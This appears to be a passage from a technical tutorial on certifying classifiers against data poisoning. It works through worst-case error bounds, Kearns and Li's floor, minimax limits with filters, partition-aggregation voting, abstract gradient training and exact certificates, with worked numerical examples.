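The spam-count example is small enough that we can calculate both a lower and an upper limit on the worst-case error. Three clean records have the value 2, the attacker adds one record $r$ between 0 and 6, and the model predicts the average. Adding a 5 moves the prediction from 2 to 2.75, so the worst-case error is at least 0.75. The average is $(6+r)/4$, which always lies between 1.5 and 3, so the worst-case error is at most 1. It is exactly 1, because adding a 6 moves the prediction to 3.

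A cruder proof could use only the fact that all four records lie between 0 and 6. The average must then lie in that range too, so the error is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to be of much use. Because a high certificate can come from a loose proof, it is no evidence that a pipeline is fragile. A failed attack is likewise little evidence that a pipeline is robust.

Some proved results about poisoning aren't certificates in this sense. A network's poisoning threshold can rule out chosen target parameters, but an attacker may reach other bad ones. SEVER's guarantee holds only up to an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a numerical bound for a particular dataset.

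### A floor that no learner can beat

In Kearns and Li's model of malicious errors, each training example comes from the adversary with probability $\eta$. They proved that, in general, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 3\%$, the floor is $0.03/0.97 \approx 3.1\%$.

The argument works by making two possible worlds look the same. Take 10,000 training emails, of which 300 come from the adversary and 9,700 are clean. Suppose 300 of the clean emails are of one rare kind, and nothing in the other emails reveals whether that kind is spam. If it is spam, the adversary sends 300 more with the label ham. If it is ham, the adversary sends 300 with the label spam. The learner sees 300 of each label either way, and collecting more data doesn't help because both numbers grow together. Whatever the learner decides about this kind of email, it is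 wrong in one of the two worlds, and then it misclassifies $300/9{,}700 \approx 3.1\%$ of ordinary mail. (A learner that tosses a coin is right half the time, so its average error can be lower than the floor. The theorem concerns what it can guarantee.)

The floor is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. It reaches 100% at $\eta = 50\%$, which matches the natural limit on the attacker's budget.

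The theorem applies when the learner must handle any distribution of inputs and at least two of its candidate rules agree on some inputs and disagree on others. The adversary must also be able to submit any input with any label.

Damage to a particular dataset can be lower than the floor if the rest of the data determines the label of every rare group, or if a filter rejects the examples the adversary needs. It was lower for MNIST 1–7 in Koh and colleagues' tests of filters. Damage to a particular pipeline, such as their filtered SVM on Enron, can also be much higher than the floor, because the theorem applies to the best possible learner. The floor therefore limits what any defence can guarantee in general, but a tester needs a separate upper limit on the damage to a given pipeline.

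### A limit for pipelines with a fixed filter

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived an upper limit on the damage for a pipeline that filters its data and then trains a model with a convex loss. The filter accepts only points in a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, which the attacker can't influence. Like the min-max attack, the derivation replaces the test loss with the training loss on the $n$ clean and $\epsilon n$ poisoned points together, which is reasonable if the model doesn't overfit. It also assumes that the model changes little when the filter removes some clean points. Training minimises the total loss, so the trained model's total is at most the total for any fixed parameters $\theta$. Each poisoned point adds to the total for $\theta$ at most the largest loss that $\theta$ gives on any point in $\mathcal{F}$.

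For every $\theta$, the worst-case loss is therefore at most about

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\mathcal{D}_c}\ell(\theta;x,y) + \epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The tester looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes $U$, using the same alternating calculation as the min-max attack. This produces both a limit and a candidate attack. For convex losses, Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the limit and the total training loss under this attack shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. With hinge loss, the limit also applies to the error rate, because every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1.

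A one-feature classifier shows when the limit is tight. Suppose every clean point has $yx = 2$ and there is no penalty, so the clean loss is zero at $\theta = 0.5$. If the filter accepts points with $yx$ between $-1$ and $2$, the worst accepted point has a loss of 1.5. With 3% poison the limit is $0.03 \times 1.5 = 0.045$, so no attack can push the error above 4.5%. The table also includes a filter that accepts points down to $yx = -20$.

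| Lowest accepted $yx$ | Poison relative to clean data | Clean loss under the best attack | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3% | 0 | 0.045 |
| −20 | 3% | 0 | 0.33 |
| −20 | 11% | at least 1.10 | 1.11 |

At 3%, the poison can't outweigh the clean data under either filter, so the attack has no effect. The limit is still above zero because it includes the loss on the poisoned points themselves. At 11%, copies of the point at $-20$ make training return $\theta = -0.05$, which fits the poison and misclassifies every clean point. The limit is then almost equal to the damage the attack does, so the method is most precise when the model fits the poison.

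Steinhardt and colleagues trained an SVM behind a filter that knew the true class centres. The filter limited each point's distance from its class centre, both overall and along the line between the centres, with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data. Even with poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean data, they certified an error of at most 7% on MNIST 1–7 and 10% on Dogfish. None of their attacks pushed the error above 4% on either dataset, which leaves a gap of a few percentage points between the strongest attack and the certified limit.

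Text was much easier to attack. With the same kind of filter in place, 3% poison raised the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23%. IMDB has many irrelevant features and its class centres are close together, so the filter still allows a lot of damage. The limits on IMDB and Enron were far above the damage the attacks actually did. One reason is that the calculation allows fractional word counts, whereas a real attack has to use whole numbers. The limit is still valid, because ignoring this restriction can only help the attacker.

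These certificates are approximate because they depend on the two assumptions about overfitting and filtering. Thresholds at the 70th percentile discard many clean points, which makes the second assumption, that filtering hardly changes the model, less plausible. The calculation also needs the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the calculation to compare defences at the design stage.

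### When the attacker can move the filter

If a filter is fitted to the incoming data, the attacker can shift the region it accepts. At 30% poison, this raised the error on MNIST 1–7 to 40%, compared with a certified limit of 7% for the fixed filter. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 22%.

The attack put almost all its points in one place, which rotated the line between the class centres until the filter accepted points far outside the original region. This takes a lot of poison, because a small share of poisoned points can't move a class centre far.

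With at most 5% poison, MNIST 1–7 still looked safe, with a largest training loss of 0.12. This is weaker evidence than the result for the fixed filter, because the search for the worst set of poisoned points samples their proportions at random and could miss a worse set. The theorem guaranteeing that the upper limit matches the loss the attack achieves also no longer applies. A tester who quotes a certificate should therefore check what data the operator uses to fit the filter, since the 7% figure would be badly misleading for a pipeline that refits its filter every week.

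### Voting among models trained on separate data

Another approach, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021 as deep partition aggregation, changes the pipeline to make the proof easy. The operator splits the training data into $N$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for false labels, in which the rule for splitting ignores the labels, so each false label affects one part and at most one vote.

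Suppose 50 models vote 32 to 18. Each model that changes sides shrinks the lead by two, so after seven changes the vote is 25 to 25. If ties favour the original winner, the prediction survives seven false labels, wherever the attacker puts them. In general, the number of false labels that a prediction is certain to survive is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 0 if ties favour the winner and 1 otherwise. (With more than two classes, use the rival that gives the lowest result.) If ties favoured the runner-up, the vote of 32 to 18 would survive only six.

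Each time an attacker replaces a record, they can affect two models by removing a record from one part and adding one to another. The same vote then survives only three replacements. The part each record goes to also must not depend on other records that the attacker might change. This is harder to ensure when records are linked, as in a social network. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) handles this by assigning each link to a part according to the features of the two nodes it joins.

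The proof treats each model as a black box, so the certificate still holds if an operator filters the data and chooses a penalty weight separately for each part of the training data. That makes voting attractive for pipelines whose filters and hyperparameters depend on the poisoned data, as long as the parts share nothing the attacker can influence.

The price is that each model has little data to learn from. No vote among $N$ models can survive more than $N/2$ false labels. If each model trains on $m$ records, the certified share of the data is therefore at most

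$$\frac{1}{2m}.$$

Certifying a budget of 3% would limit each model to at most 16 training records, so the 4,137 emails in Enron would have to be split among about 260 classifiers. When the attacker controls only labels, the operator can partly make up for the small training sets by first learning features from all the unlabeled images, as Levine and Feizi did.

### From single predictions to total error

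An indiscriminate attacker cares about the error over all inputs, while a vote certifies one prediction at a time. To connect the two, the tester counts the test inputs that the clean model classifies correctly and whose certificates cover at least $r$ changes. Their share is the certified accuracy at budget $r$. No attack with $r$ changes can make any of these predictions wrong, so the error on the test set is at most

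$$1 - \text{certified accuracy}.$$

This limit is loose because it lets the attacker choose a different attack for every input. A real attacker has to pick one set of poisoned records for all of them. Suppose three models vote on three inputs with two classes:

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |

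Each input has a vote of 2 to 1, which one corrupted model could overturn, so the certified accuracy for one false label is zero and the upper limit on the error is 100%. But corrupting any one model changes the result for only two of the three inputs (inputs 1 and 3 in the case of model A), so the true worst-case error is 67%.

The certificate also assumes that one false label is enough to change a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic when a part contains thousands of records. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many labels the attacker must flip to change each model's vote, then find the combination of models that changes the prediction with the fewest flips in total. In the vote of 32 to 18, the attacker has to change eight votes. If each takes at least three flips, the prediction survives 23 false labels instead of seven.

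With this information, a few large parts can be better than many small ones. For CIFAR-10, with strongly regularised models, the median correct prediction survived 219 label flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. For MNIST, it survived 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. The advantage depends on the strength of the regularisation. When it was very weak on CIFAR-10, a few false labels could change even a model trained on a large part, and more parts gave better certificates.

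These medians still leave a high upper limit on error. At 219 flips, or 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training data, half of the correct predictions are no longer certified. Even if the clean accuracy were 90%, the limit on total error would be 55%.

### Bounding every parameter value training could reach

Most operators would rather certify the model they already have than train hundreds of small ones. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, follow ordinary gradient descent and keep a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. At each step, the method, Abstract Gradient Training, does the following:

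1. For each example in the batch, bound the gradient over all the parameter values that earlier poisoning could have produced.
2. Assume that the attacker corrupts the $n$ examples that would change the gradient most, and add their effect to the bounds.
3. Lower each parameter's lower limit by the learning rate times the largest possible gradient, and its upper limit by the learning rate times the smallest.

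After training, the tester calculates the range of scores that these parameters could give to a test input. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction. For regression, the same ranges give an upper limit on the mean squared error.

The limits are valid but can widen quickly. In the spam-count example, training starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes gradient steps on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.5. The gradient is $\theta$ minus the average of the four records, and the attacker can set that average anywhere from 1.5 to 3.

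| Steps | Proved range for $\theta$ | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 to 1.50 | 0.75 to 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 to 2.63 | 1.13 to 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.19 to 3.75 | 1.31 to 2.63 |
| 4 | −0.94 to 5.16 | 1.41 to 2.81 |

By the fourth step, the proof allows values that no average of these records could take. It combines the lowest $\theta$ with the gradient for the highest $\theta$, although no single training run could have both. A similar problem arises across the parameters of a network, because the method picks the $n$ worst examples separately for each one. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful limits often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. The limits are also looser for deeper and wider networks and for problems with more than two classes.

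The budget $n$ applies to each batch, so it also covers an attacker who controls $n$ examples in the whole dataset. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training has to clip each example's gradient, because otherwise a single example could have unlimited influence. Clipping can make the model less accurate. The certificate holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the data, so an operator who retrains with a new random seed needs a new certificate.

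The most informative experiment used retinal scans. Sosnin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to separate normal from abnormal scans, leaving out the rarest disease, and then retrained its final layers on batches of 6,000 images, half of them showing that disease. If the attacker could change only labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy up to about 600 false labels per batch. Beyond that, the certificate couldn't guarantee that retraining was better than keeping the old model. If the attacker could change pixel values by up to 0.02, the limit was about 500 images. These figures hold only if the attacker can't affect the first layers.

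On MNIST with false labels, the method never did better than voting among 3,000 models. It beat randomised smoothing, a certificate for linear models based on random changes to the labels, but only when few labels were false. Its main advantage is that it usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and produces one model, while the voting system has to store 3,000.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to removing and adding training points, so it also applies to machine unlearning and differential privacy.

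### Exact certificates

An exact certificate gives an upper limit equal to the damage the best attack can do. Researchers have achieved this in two ways, both with severe restrictions.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) express the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. A solver searches for more damaging attacks while lowering a proved limit on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the best attack found equals the limit, it is the exact worst case. If the solver runs out of time first, the tester still has a real attack and a valid limit.

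The experiments used linear models on datasets of 80 to 320 training records. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour for up to five false labels, but not for six or more. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. On these small datasets, earlier methods that track parameter ranges certified an accuracy of 0%, while the exact method certified a higher accuracy. The method can help show where a faster certificate loses precision, but it is far too slow for a dataset like Enron.

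Mohgaonkar and colleagues reach much larger datasets by restricting the attacker to false labels and the model to infinitely wide neural networks. Training such a network is equivalent to a kernel method, which compares a test input with every training example. With two classes and strong enough regularisation, the prediction is the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i Q_i,$$

where $Q_i$ measures how similar training example $i$ is to the test input. The similarities don't depend on the labels, so flipping a label only reverses the sign of one term. The best attack flips the largest terms that support the prediction until the total changes sign. Suppose the terms are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −3, which add up to 12. Flipping the 5 leaves 2, so one false label can never change the prediction. Flipping the 4 as well takes the total to −6, so two can.

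An earlier exact method for wide networks, published in 2025, could handle only a few hundred training examples. The new method produced non-trivial certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the training data. Levine and Feizi's voting method could not certify any test image beyond 500 false labels. A single model trained on all the data also had much higher certified accuracy than a vote among similar models, which suggests that splitting the data can reduce robustness when the model is already hard to change.

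The result is only approximate for real networks, which have finite width. The error shrinks as the layers get wider, but a tester can't treat the result as a guarantee for an ordinary network. The infinitely wide CIFAR-10 model was also simple, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, on top of features that a separate network had learned without labels. The certificate assumes those features are trustworthy.

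### Choosing a certificate

The methods cover different attackers, so the budgets in the table can't be ranked directly.

| Method | What the attacker may change | Model | Budget in experiments | Effect on clean accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax limit | adds points that pass a fixed filter | linear | 30% of clean data | whatever the filter costs | repeated search for the worst accepted point |
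| Voting | labels or whole records | any | up to 500 of 50,000 labels | each model has less data | up to thousands of models |
| Parameter ranges | labels, features or whole records | trained by gradient descent | about 600 labels per batch of 6,000 | possible loss from clipping or shorter training | usually under twice ordinary training |
| Exact, wide networks | labels | infinitely wide networks | 1,000 of 50,000 labels | some, from strong regularisation | one sort of the training examples per prediction |
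| Exact, mixed-integer | labels, features or whole records | linear in experiments | 5 of 100 labels | none | up to an hour per budget |

Operators should separately measure how much clean accuracy a certified model loses compared with the model they would otherwise deploy. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the accuracy of their strongly regularised models as competitive, but that does not replace this comparison. A certified limit of 20% error under attack does not justify deploying a model with 18% error in everyday use if the ordinary model has 5%.

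Most of the methods also certify only part of the pipeline. The minimax limit covers a filter and training, while the parameter ranges and the exact certificates assume fixed hyperparameters. If the operator uses poisoned data to choose the penalty weight, the attacker can move the pipeline to a setting the certificate doesn't cover. If only a few settings are permitted, the tester can calculate a certificate for each and report the worst, which covers any choice among them. Voting avoids this problem by repeating the whole procedure within each part of the training data, but each training set is then much smaller.

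For linear classifiers with well-separated classes and a filter fitted to trusted data, the minimax limit is close enough to the damage the attacks cause to be useful. For text classifiers like the one trained on Enron, the gap between the limit and that damage is still wide.
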